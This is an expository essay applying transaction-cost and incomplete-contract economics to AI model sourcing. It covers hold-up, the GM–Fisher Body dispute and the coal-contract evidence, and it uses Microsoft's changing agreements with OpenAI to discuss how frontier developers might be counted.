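# Make-or-buy decisions and the number of frontier AI developers

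## Why firms make what they could buy, and what counts as a frontier developer

A make-or-buy decision is a company's choice between producing something it needs and buying it from another firm. Car makers decide whether to make or buy body parts, and power stations whether to mine or buy coal. Companies whose products rely on artificial intelligence have a similar choice about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They can pay to use a model that runs on someone else's computers, adapt a model that anyone may download, or train one from scratch. Only a few organisations can produce a model at the frontier, meaning close to the highest general ability that any model has reached. Their number matters for governance because five developers can agree on a rule, or be inspected, more easily than fifteen.

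A company that stops buying a model and trains its own often does not become a frontier developer. Its model may be a narrow system that does little besides draft contracts, or a reworked copy of a model that another developer spent far more to create. Telling these cases apart from new frontier developers takes some understanding of why the company stopped buying, and a definition of "frontier developer" strict enough to count with. Economists have studied why firms make what they could buy since 1937.

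### The cost of using a market

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the British economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist. Textbooks of his day described how prices direct labour and materials to their best use. Coase pointed out that inside a company, a workman changes departments because a manager orders it, not because prices change. He argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long contract avoids some of this repetition, but the further ahead it runs, the less precisely the buyer can specify what it will want. The parties therefore agree only on limits, and the buyer decides the details later. Coase thought that once the buyer directs the work in this way, the relationship may already amount to a firm.

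He also noted that a sales tax makes firms larger than they would otherwise be, because it applies to purchases but not to the same work done inside a company. A rule that burdened the sale of access to AI models, but left companies free to use their own, would also tend to make firms larger.

Transaction cost economics, the theory that grew out of Coase's paper, holds that firms make an input themselves when contracting for it would cost more than organising its production in-house. Stated that loosely, the theory can explain anything after the fact. In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), the American economist Oliver Williamson opened with this complaint and answered it by naming three attributes of a transaction that an observer can assess in advance: asset specificity (how much value an investment loses if the relationship behind it ends), uncertainty, and how often the transaction recurs.

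Buying remains the default in Williamson's account. When transaction costs are low, a supplier with many customers can produce at a larger scale than any one of them could, smooth out demand that peaks at different times, and spare them the bureaucracy of another department. These advantages are large for AI models, because a training run costs the same whether one customer or a million will use the result, and chips that one customer leaves idle overnight can serve another.

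Asset specificity is the most important reason in the theory. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) counted machines, locations, brand names and people's skills among the assets that can be specific to one relationship. Skills are the easiest to overlook. In 1979 he had borrowed an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran well in Germany. The Hungarian plant lacked know-how that nobody had written down. A buyer that builds up such know-how around one supplier may start with a dozen bidders and find at renewal that only one can serve it well.

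### Hold-up, and what ownership changes

Dependence on one supplier can do harm because no long contract settles everything beforehand. Economists call such contracts incomplete, since nobody can foresee every circumstance or describe it precisely enough for a court. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs up for many years of coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter. The contract permits high-ash coal, which is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn. The plant can ask for cleaner coal, but the mine can demand a high price because hauling coal from anywhere else would be very expensive.

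This is hold-up, in which one party uses the other's dependence, after the investment, to demand better terms or to withdraw. Much of the damage comes before any dispute, and it occurs even if there never is one. An owner who foresees trouble may build the plant at an equal distance from several mines, paying more for transport every year to stay free to switch between them.

The plant's owner could also buy the mine. Earlier theory did not make clear why this would help, since a self-interested mine owner would merely become a self-interested employee. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) argues that ownership matters because a contract grants only specific rights. The asset's owner keeps the residual rights of control, which cover every decision about the asset that the contract has not given away. For example, if a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of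 a book and then wants a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

In their model, the managers of two firms sign a contract at date 0 and then make investments, a₁ and a₂, that no contract can specify, such as the effort of fitting one firm's operations to the other's. At date 1 the circumstances become clear, and the remaining production decisions, q₁ and q₂, must be made. The owner of each firm's assets has the right to make them, but the two sides can bargain over them at no cost, so they reach an efficient decision whoever owns what. Ownership determines how they split the gains. Each manager anticipates the split at date 0 and invests less if the other side will capture much of the return. One firm should therefore buy the other only when gaining control raises its productivity more than losing control lowers the productivity of the other firm's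 managers.

A mine manager who owns the mine can act on her ideas for running it better. If she sells it and stays on as an employee, she needs permission, and the new owner can take part of the benefit, so she has less reason to look for ideas. Hart adds that buying the mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable, because she can then hold up the new owner by demanding a much higher salary. This condition closely fits AI development.

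An AI model's central asset is its weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine how it responds. Whoever controls the weights decides what a supply contract leaves open, including when to retire the model, which uses to forbid, who gets scarce capacity first, and whether to offer a better version to a competitor. A customer that obtains its own copy of the weights acquires most of these rights for that model, but not the ability to make the next one, which depends on the people who build it. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that losing a single lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or even years.

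### Between market and firm

Many arrangements, known as hybrids, fall between a simple purchase and full ownership. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, for example, combined a long contract with an equity stake and exclusive rights. In a hybrid, each side keeps its own profits and management, which preserves the incentive to perform, and each gives the other some protection against a sudden exit. Williamson at first considered hybrids unstable and hard to organise. By 1985 he had concluded that they were much more common than he had thought, according to an article on the website of the Society for Institutional & Organizational Economics.

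A company can also end up with a hybrid when it believes it has left the market altogether. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) examines companies that stop renting business software and write their own with AI coding agents. They own the code but rent the AI that writes and maintains it, so Klotz classes the result as a hybrid. By the same reasoning, a company that builds its own model from another developer's also has a hybrid, since it does some of the work itself and depends on outsiders for the rest.

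### What ties a customer to one model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model makes specific investments almost without noticing. Its engineers write prompts (the standing instructions that accompany each request) to suit that model. They connect tools in the format the model handles best, build evaluations (sets of test cases for quality) around its known mistakes, and design the product around what it does quickly and reliably. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the result learning-based lock-in. According to the paper, the company's staff learn more about the model's strengths and failures with each month of use. Adapting later models of the same family becomes cheaper, while moving to an unfamiliar one means recalibrating much of the work.

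They put this into a two-period model. An established supplier sets its fee and decides how much technical information to publish, a customer adapts the supplier's AI model, and a rival supplier appears in the second period. When learning is strong enough, the established supplier charges a low fee early on, and the customer uses the AI model heavily, learns a lot about it, and stays. Low prices in the first period are therefore no evidence that a customer will be free to leave in the second. In their model, merging the supplier and customer raises their joint profit when learning is strong but can lower it when learning is weak, because the merged firm commits itself to its own AI model and gives up a rival that may be cheaper to adapt.

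The evidence so far on how specific these investments are mostly concerns prompts. Researchers optimise a prompt for one model, give it to another, and measure how much of the gain remains. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which used 400 questions from a test of logical inference, transferred prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% relative to the receiving model's ordinary performance. The tuning was therefore mostly of no use to other models and sometimes harmful. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested prompts that make a model's answers more varied. On one small model, prompts from two other small models achieved 64–67% of the gain in diversity that its own prompts did.

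Transferring prompts between models had better results on chess puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers helped, 16 hurt and two changed nothing. In a few cases, the transferred prompt beat the one researchers had tuned for the receiving model.

Prompts are only partly specific to one model, and how much a company loses by switching depends on which model it switches to. Prompts are also the cheapest item to replace, since software can search for new ones automatically. A company that changes models must also repeat its quality tests and relearn which errors to expect. None of these experiments measured the cost of that work, so they probably understate how specific a whole product is to its model.

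Usage data are consistent with dependence but don't prove it. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. In its data to April 2026, analysed in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. But switching models on OpenRouter is technically simple, so some developers who use only one model may have made no investment specific to it and simply like it.

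A customer can also choose to be less dependent on its supplier. Williamson noted in his lecture that asset specificity is partly a design choice, since a buyer can ask for a more standard product and accept somewhat worse performance. A software company can reduce its dependence by writing plainer prompts and keeping a second supplier whose model its engineers test regularly, much as a power company can build its plant midway between several mines.

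The second of Williamson's attributes is uncertainty, and AI customers face a lot of it. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with prices for the cheapest class of models halving every 1.1 years. Prices for flagship models followed no steady trend, largely because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that do not. A company that always needs the best model therefore cannot count on falling prices when it budgets.

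The buyer also cannot count on the same model staying available. Lu and colleagues observe that the major suppliers often replace or withdraw a version within months to roughly a year, and they warn that a supplier may change its prices or suspend service without notice. A supplier may also become a competitor. Cursor, which made an AI code editor, built its product on models from several developers while two of the largest, Anthropic and OpenAI, sold their own coding agents.

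Falling prices do not remove this dependence either. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how suppliers store the repeated parts of a customer's requests, which lowers the bill but ties the customer's working processes to that supplier, so switching can become harder. The paper also treats open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, as a check on suppliers even when few customers adopt them. A customer that could credibly switch to one gets a better price from its current supplier.

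The remaining attribute is frequency. A special arrangement costs money to set up, and a company recovers that cost only if it uses the arrangement often. A successful AI product makes very frequent transactions, because it sends requests to its model around the clock. With such large and steady volume, a company can spread the fixed cost of its own model over many requests.

### Four rungs of sourcing

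"Make" and "buy" are the two ends of a range of options. Lu and colleagues describe such a range for governments, and companies have much the same options. Four options cover most cases.

API access means paying to use a model that runs on the supplier's or a cloud provider's computers, without receiving its weights. Light fine-tuning is a short round of additional training on the customer's examples, often changing only a small share of the parameters. If the underlying model is closed, the fine-tuned version stays on the supplier's computers, and the customer loses access when the supplier withdraws it.

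Higher up, a company takes an open-weight model and changes it substantially. It may begin with continued pretraining, which is further general training of a base model (the product of the first, general stage of training), usually on text from one field. Next comes post-training, which uses examples or reinforcement learning to shape how the model behaves and performs tasks. The top rung is training from scratch, in which the company produces its own base model from raw data.

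| Rung | What the company controls | What it still needs from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Prompts, tools and product | The model, every day |
| Light fine-tuning | Also its training examples and, with open weights, the adjusted model | The model, every day if its weights are closed; otherwise its successor |
| Continued pretraining and post-training of an open-weight model | A complete, altered copy of the weights | A new base model for each generation |
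| Training from scratch | The base model and everything after it | Nothing, unless it trains on another model's outputs |

Training a model from scratch takes far more computing than adapting an existing one, according to figures collected by Lu and colleagues. Singapore's SEA-LION project used about 76,000 hours of chip time to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model of Meta's Llama family to Southeast Asian languages. Meta used about 6.4 million hours, some eighty times as much, to train a model of that size, Llama 3 70B, from scratch. Still, a determined organisation of moderate size can train a model from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle did so with Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, for about $2.75 million in computing. Figures like this often cover only the final training run and leave out salaries, data and failed attempts, so the true cost of such a project is well above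 the reported figure.

### An invented example

A simple inequality shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a company uses V million tokens a year. Its supplier charges p per million, and running a model of its own would cost c per million. Keeping that model up to date would cost a further F per year. In any year there is a probability q that the company loses its supply, through a withdrawal, a ban or terms it cannot accept, and the loss would cost it L. Buying then costs pV + qL on average, and building costs F + cV. Building is cheaper when

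F < (p − c)V + qL

The numbers in this example are invented. Let F be $40 million, the saving p − c be $2 per million tokens, the volume be 10 trillion tokens a year (so V is 10 million), and L be $60 million. The company would save $20 million a year on tokens, which is too little on its own to justify building. If q is 0.25, the risk of losing supply adds $15 million, and the total of $35 million is still below $40 million, so the company buys. If q rises to 0.4, the risk adds $24 million, which brings the total to $44 million, so the company builds. The two options cost the same at q = 1/3.

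The technology is the same in both cases; only the company's trust in its supplier has fallen. Asset specificity raises L, because a company with more work tied to one model loses more if that model becomes unavailable. If the company in the example cut L to $30 million by keeping a second supplier ready, it would continue to buy even at q = 0.4, since the total would be only $32 million ($20 million + $12 million). A price cut could have the same effect. If building saved $1 per million tokens instead of $2, the total at q = 0.4 would be $34 million, and the company would buy. Cheap open-weight models can therefore reduce the number of companies that build by forcing suppliers to charge less.

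F has to be a yearly cost because a model loses value over time. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) points out that when banks and other institutions train models internally, even a model that matches the market at a given moment falls behind as the large suppliers release improved versions. A company that treated training as a one-time purchase would underestimate the cost of building, perhaps badly.

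The formula has weaknesses. It assumes that the company's own model does the job as well as the one it replaces. It also treats q as known, although customers find it hard to predict a supplier's future conduct. Most importantly, it assumes that building ends the risk, which is true only near the top of the ladder. A company that adapts open-weight models still runs some risk that no suitable successor appears. If that risk is 0.1 a year and the loss is still L, building removes only 0.3 of the original 0.4. The right-hand side falls to $38 million, and the company should buy after all.

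*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) is a real counterpart for the cost terms alone. It compares the full cost of running open-weight models on a company's own hardware with the cost of commercial API access, to find when the hardware pays for itself. Hardware and token prices are observable, but a company's estimates of q and L are usually private. An outsider who infers them from the decision can make the theory fit any outcome, which was the complaint Williamson set out to answer. Economists who tested the theory in older industries such as cars and coal looked for measures of dependence that did not come from the decision.

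### Frontier-capable and independent

No term in the inequality refers to the frontier. The company in the example wants a model that can do the company's work at an acceptable price. If $40 million a year pays for a specialised model that handles customer complaints, the company has good reason not to build a more capable one. Counting frontier developers therefore requires one test of what an organisation can produce and another of whom it depends on.

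A frontier-capable developer is an organisation able to produce a model close to the best in general ability. "Close" needs a numerical limit, such as requiring that the developer's best model trail the leading public model by no more than six months on a stated set of general tests. A three-month limit will give a lower count of developers than a one-year limit, so a count means little unless its cut-off is stated. Strength in one field is not enough, so a developer whose model is the best at reading contracts but mediocre at mathematics and programming does not qualify.

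A developer is independent if it could keep producing models as good as its current ones even if any one model supplier cut it off. The test is about future models because nobody can take back weights that a company has already downloaded.

An organisation can pass either test and fail the other. Switzerland's public Apertus project trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, using about 6 million hours of chip time according to Lu and colleagues. The project is independent, because no model supplier could stop it from training another model, but Apertus is far from the frontier in general ability. Olmo's makers are also independent but not frontier-capable.

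The opposite case would be a company with a large post-training budget that takes the strongest open-weight model available and improves it until it rivals the best in the world. Judged by ability, the company is frontier-capable. But if the laboratory behind the base model stops publishing weights, and no other laboratory publishes a model as strong, the company has no competitive base for its next model and falls behind as others advance. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can create the same dependence in a company that trains from scratch, if its model owes its ability to outputs that a supplier can stop selling.

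A company can also gain or lose independence without doing anything. While two laboratories publish base models of similar strength, a company that adapts one could switch to the other, so it passes the test. It fails as soon as either laboratory stops publishing its models. The test covers only suppliers of models, so a developer that rents all its chips from a single cloud provider may pass and still have to stop training when the provider ends the lease.

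## How well the theory predicted choices in cars and coal

Economists can check whether a car part fits only one make, or whether a power station stands beside a coal mine, without asking the company why it chose to make or buy. But the best-known evidence is a single merger, and economists who have read its records disagree about what happened.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, first calculated how much a party can lose in a hold-up. In their example, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day. The owner pays $1,500 a day to operate the press and $4,000 a day in fixed costs, so he breaks even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can push the rent down almost to that figure and still keep the press, so the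 owner risks losing nearly $2,000 a day. The paper calls the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi-rent. As it grows, contracts that protect it become more expensive to write and enforce, while the cost of managing the press inside the publisher's own firm need not change, so common ownership becomes more likely.

The theory's main historical example was General Motors (GM), which bought car bodies from Fisher Body. Around 1919, car makers were moving from open, largely wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required specialised stamping machines. To encourage Fisher to invest in them, GM agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from the company for ten years. This meant GM could no longer threaten to switch suppliers, but Fisher could have charged a monopoly price. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6%, excluding interest on capital from the cost.

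Demand for closed cars then soared. Fisher produced far more bodies for each dollar of capital but still charged GM a 17.6% markup on its other costs, and GM thought the price too high. According to the paper, Fisher also refused to put its plants next to GM's assembly plants. GM found the relationship intolerable by 1924 and completed a merger with Fisher in 1926.

Coase went back to the trial records and company papers and, in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000), found "no evidence that a holdup occurred." GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and bought the remaining 40% in 1926. The body plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 were near GM's assembly plants. Fred Fisher joined GM's executive committee in 1922, and his brother Lawrence took charge of Cadillac in 1925. Coase thought it absurd that men in such positions would have deliberately raised GM's costs,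 or that GM would have promoted them if they had. He believed GM bought the remaining shares because it wanted to involve the brothers more closely in running the whole company and worried about who might end up with those shares.

Coase had doubted since 1932 that specific assets usually lead to mergers. Businessmen had told him that a customer could buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. A. O. Smith of Milwaukee made car frames for GM on good terms for decades, although much of its machinery was specific to GM. Other critics reached similar conclusions about Fisher. According to Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006), *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) found trust rather than opportunism before the merger and attributed the merger to better coordination of production and inventories.

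Klein replied in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000). He accepted that Fisher had generally built its early plants near GM's, but argued that the contract worked well until 1924 and broke down afterwards. GM's output rose 42% in 1925 and another 48% in 1926, while closed bodies grew from 24% of the industry's sales in 1923 to 72% in 1926. GM wanted a large new body plant in Flint, beside its Buick works. Fisher refused to build it and kept supplying Buick from Detroit, 57 miles away. GM had to pay the extra transport and labour costs plus a 17.6% markup. Alfred Sloan, GM's president at the time, later testified that buying the rest of Fisher "was a must". Roider (2006), in *Fisher Body revisited*, built a formal model in which the jump in demand is also pivotal.

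Fisher had reasons to resist building a plant in Flint. Its contract with GM had only about four years left, after which GM could have held it up, and the plant would have been less useful for serving other customers, such as Chrysler.

Klein later changed his account. In *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors* (2007) he argued that Fisher held up GM by making it pay half the cost of new body plants, and in *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009) he dated this to 1922. The 17.6% was supposed to cover Fisher's capital costs, so Fisher's profits rose when GM took over part of them. GM could not easily refuse, because the exclusive contract prevented it from buying elsewhere. On this view, the plants' good locations are not evidence against a hold-up, because Fisher threatened to build in worse places and GM paid it not to.

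This version fits Coase's facts, but it makes the case weaker evidence for the theory. In 2000 Klein had described 1922 as part of the period when the contract worked well. If a hold-up can leave the plants in the right place and the supplier's owners on the customer's executive committee, outsiders will struggle to tell it from ordinary bargaining. Both sides agree that there was a dispute over Flint, that a body plant opened there after the merger, and that GM's 60% stake did not give it control at first. For five years GM's shares were held in a trust that could act only if all four trustees agreed, and Fisher's side had named two of them. A company that buys a large stake in its supplier may therefore remain exposed to that supplier.

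### Which parts, and how long a contract

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, studied which components Ford and GM made themselves. They compared many components using a probit model, which estimated the probability that each was made in-house from its features, mainly the engineering effort that went into its design. A supplier that develops a part before production begins learns things about it that no competitor knows. According to the paper's conclusion, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022), the car makers tended to keep design and manufacturing in-house when this knowledge would have given a supplier an advantage to exploit.

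Car makers were more likely to produce a component in-house if it took more engineering effort or if only one car maker used it. Both effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a result this strong less than one time in twenty. But engineering effort is an ambiguous measure, because a part that takes a lot of design work is also complex, and complexity makes a contract harder to write even if any competent supplier could take over the job.

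Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. For each contract, he measured the length of the commitment made at signing and the importance of investments specific to the relationship. The clearest example is a power station built at the mouth of a mine. He found strong support for the prediction that parties commit for longer when these investments matter more.

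He measured the length of contracts, so the study shows that buyers can respond to dependence on a supplier without making the product themselves. By analogy, a company that depends heavily on one AI developer may sign a longer contract instead of training its own model.

Both studies have a selection problem, because companies choose their investments and contracts together. A utility may build beside a mine because it already expects a long and friendly relationship with the mining company. Long contracts would then accompany specific investments even if the investments had not caused them. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, reduced this problem by studying the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which changed how specific some utilities' coal purchases were for reasons unrelated to their existing contracts. He compared changes in the affected contracts with changes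 in less affected ones and found wide support for the theory. His result makes Joskow's more credible, at least for coal.

### The verdict on the whole literature

In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), Lafontaine and Slade reviewed decades of studies on vertical integration, which means owning more than one stage of production. They wrote that "the weight of the evidence is overwhelming" on the theory's predictions about making or buying. The table counts the results they collected on asset specificity. Some studies appear in more than one row.

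| Kind of specific investment | Example of a measure | Results | Significantly more integration | Remaining results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical equipment | How specialised a part is | 5 | 3 | 2 positive but not significant |
| Skills and know-how | Training, engineering effort | 7 | 6 | 1 significantly negative |
| Capacity for one buyer | Buyer's share of purchases | 3 | 2 | 1 positive but not significant |
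| Location | Power station at a mine | 3 | 1 | 1 positive and 1 negative, neither significant |
| Timing | Importance of on-time delivery | 4 | 3 | 1 positive but not significant |
| General measures | How few firms offer the same product | 3 | 3 | None |

Eighteen of the 25 results are positive and significant. Only one is significantly negative, and it comes from a study of shoe manufacturers' decisions to own shops, not their purchases from suppliers. The evidence on skills and know-how is the most relevant to AI, because much of what ties a customer to a model is what the customer's staff have learned about it. Location, which the coal mine example illustrates, has the least support.

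A count like this shows the direction of an effect but not its size, so a theory can predict the direction almost every time and still explain only a small part of what companies do. Lafontaine and Slade judged the effect of specific investments to be economically important, but they had several doubts about the studies. Public data rarely record how specific an asset is, so most researchers relied on interviews, questionnaires and postal surveys of managers. A manager whose company makes a part itself may tend to call the part special, and the measure would then partly reflect the decision it is supposed to explain.

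The theory's central claim is that specific investments cause trouble when contracts are also incomplete. Few studies tested this combination directly, and most measured the two separately. The few that tested it supported the theory. The review warned that researchers had not always dealt well with statistical problems, but its authors found the evidence as a whole strong enough to overcome much of their scepticism.

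One exception that matters for AI comes from British manufacturing, where companies were less likely to own a supplier in a research-intensive industry, but more likely to own their suppliers when their own industry was research-intensive. Grossman and Hart's theory can explain the first result, since a takeover weakens the incentives of the supplier's managers, which does the most harm where their ideas are most important. AI laboratories are among the most research-intensive suppliers, so a customer that fears dependence on one has a reason to buy it and also a reason to leave it independent. Lafontaine and Slade found few direct tests of Grossman and Hart's theory. Where its predictions about manufacturers and suppliers differed from those of transaction cost economics, the evidence mostly favoured transaction cost economics.

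### Owning a supplier without buying from it

These studies mostly start with something a company needs and look at whether the company makes or buys it. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) started instead with plants that companies already owned. Across US goods-producing industries, they looked at plants whose products another plant in the same company could use. About half of these plants reported no shipments to their company's plants further down the production chain.

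A company cannot own a plant mainly to secure a supply of parts if that plant ships none to the company's other plants. The paper proposes that common ownership instead helps a company share intangible inputs between plants, such as management skill and know-how. Its evidence is consistent with this explanation, but know-how is much harder to record than shipments, so the explanation is less certain than the finding about shipments. The theory could still explain ownership of the other half of the plants, which did ship within the company.

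It may therefore be normal for a company that owns an AI laboratory to buy models from a competitor. Its researchers can judge what suppliers offer and adapt the models it buys. They can also estimate what a replacement would cost to build, which helps in negotiations even if the company never builds one. For counting frontier developers, the models a laboratory has produced are better evidence, because neither owning a laboratory nor buying from a competitor shows whether a company can train a model comparable to the ones it buys.

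### What is different about AI models

Car makers could bring components in-house one at a time. GM could own a body plant and still buy its frames from A. O. Smith. A frontier model is much harder to divide up, and a company must pay nearly the whole cost of training before it can use the result. A level of dependence that would have justified building a body plant may therefore be far too low to justify training a frontier model. The theory could still be right that dependence makes companies more likely to produce in-house, but many dependent companies will probably do something cheaper, such as signing a longer contract, taking a stake in the supplier or adapting an open-weight model.

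Fisher's machinery and plants were partly specific to GM, so each company could threaten the other. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, though running it costs much more, so a developer can sell the same model to thousands of customers and loses little when one leaves. Hold-up is therefore mainly a risk to the customer, except where a customer is so large that the developer has built data centres to serve it. Businessmen described a remedy to Coase in which the customer owns the special equipment. An AI developer could do something similar by giving a customer a copy of the model's weights, but it has good reason to refuse if the customer could use that copy to compete with it.

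Models also go out of date within months, while GM and Fisher signed a ten-year contract. Lafontaine and Slade list durability among the features of a specific asset that favour in-house production, and by that standard a single model gives a company little reason to build its own. The staff's knowledge of a family of models lasts longer, as does the company's need for the next model. A ten-year contract for AI models would have to cover many generations that neither side could describe at signing. GM's contract broke down even though its product was much more predictable. In AI partnerships, the terms most likely to cause a hold-up are those that govern access to future models and the customer's right to develop its own.

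## Microsoft: from a contract that limited its models to building its own

Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave it access to OpenAI's technology, including future models, until an event that nobody could define. Until October 2025, they also limited the competing models Microsoft could train itself. Microsoft had the money and chips to try to build frontier models, so its case shows how much a contract alone can limit a company.

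### A cap on Microsoft's own models

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI needed more computing power than it could pay for, so it agreed to license part of its technology to Microsoft to cover the cost. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into Copilot, its AI assistant, and sold access to them through Azure, its cloud computing business.

According to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the deal also barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. It capped the size of any model Microsoft could train, too. The companies set the cap in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 and heads its AI division, called this "a big limitation" for a company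 of Microsoft's scale.

The cap probably existed to protect OpenAI. Microsoft had rights to the weights of OpenAI's models and to some of OpenAI's confidential methods, and both would have helped it build rival models. OpenAI could risk sharing them because the contract stopped Microsoft from competing at full scale.

A private contract therefore limited the number of companies that could become frontier developers. It is less clear whether Microsoft would have become one without the contract, but it was at least preparing to. It had hired Suleyman and several researchers from his startup, Inflection, and in August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, the first general model it had trained from start to finish. Microsoft used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train it, while xAI used more than 100,000 for its Grok model, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*.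 Suleyman said careful data selection let Microsoft get so much out of so few chips. Goldman and Kahn give no figure for the contract's cap, so Microsoft could have kept the training run small either because of the contract or by choice.

Other Microsoft models from this period depended on models from outside developers. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Microsoft distilled its Phi models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and made MAI-DS-R1 by fine-tuning a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

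### The revisions of October 2025 and April 2026

In October 2025 the two companies signed a new agreement, and OpenAI (2025) published its main terms. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The agreement kept a narrower version of one restriction, under which compute thresholds would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI. OpenAI described these thresholds as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Models that Microsoft built without OpenAI's technology had no such limit.

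Under the agreement, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. But Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

Six months later, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information, the trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft thought this might breach its contract.

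| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Microsoft's licence and Azure's sale of API access stay exclusive until AGI | None; OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider |
| Role of AGI | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
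| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure | None |

Azure remained OpenAI's primary cloud, and OpenAI's products still launch there first. But Microsoft's competitors could now sell the same models, so access to OpenAI no longer set Microsoft apart.

### A contract that depended on an undefined event

OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI built AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' attempts to specify when OpenAI would have reached that point.

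OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A court would struggle to apply this definition because it doesn't specify which kinds of work count, whether a system must also be cheaper than a person, or whether a system qualifies if it beats people on tests but makes odd mistakes in an office.

A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI by profit instead. OpenAI would have achieved it when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor substitute because it also depends on how many people use a product and how many competitors sell something similar. The systems only had to be able to earn that much, so applying the test before the money arrived would have required a forecast.

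In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would check any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The agreement did not make the concept any clearer, but OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether AGI had been reached. In the terms of Grossman and Hart's theory, the companies gave outsiders part of a decision that their contract could not settle in advance.

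It mattered who decided whether AGI had been reached, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it. Better models made Microsoft's licence more valuable but also brought its possible end closer, and Microsoft was building data centres and products around those models. OpenAI could have used the threat of declaring AGI, stated or implied, to demand better terms. This is a hold-up problem that gets worse as the supplier's product improves.

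The October agreement removed most of the risk to Microsoft, which would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI. Exclusivity, the revenue share and access to OpenAI's research methods still depended on the panel. In April 2026 the companies made the remaining payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. A court can easily verify a date, but a fixed date is unrelated to whether OpenAI has built AGI, which is what the companies originally cared about. Microsoft would have a licence to AGI built in 2031 but would need a new contract for AGI built in 2033.

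### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft had formed a "superintelligence" team within days of the October agreement. The team's first major result was MAI-Thinking-1, a model that reasons at length before answering, released in June 2026. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token.

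Microsoft trained the base model on 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The main phase used 30 trillion tokens, and a second used 3.55 trillion with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. With 35 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens, that gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding any reinforcement learning.

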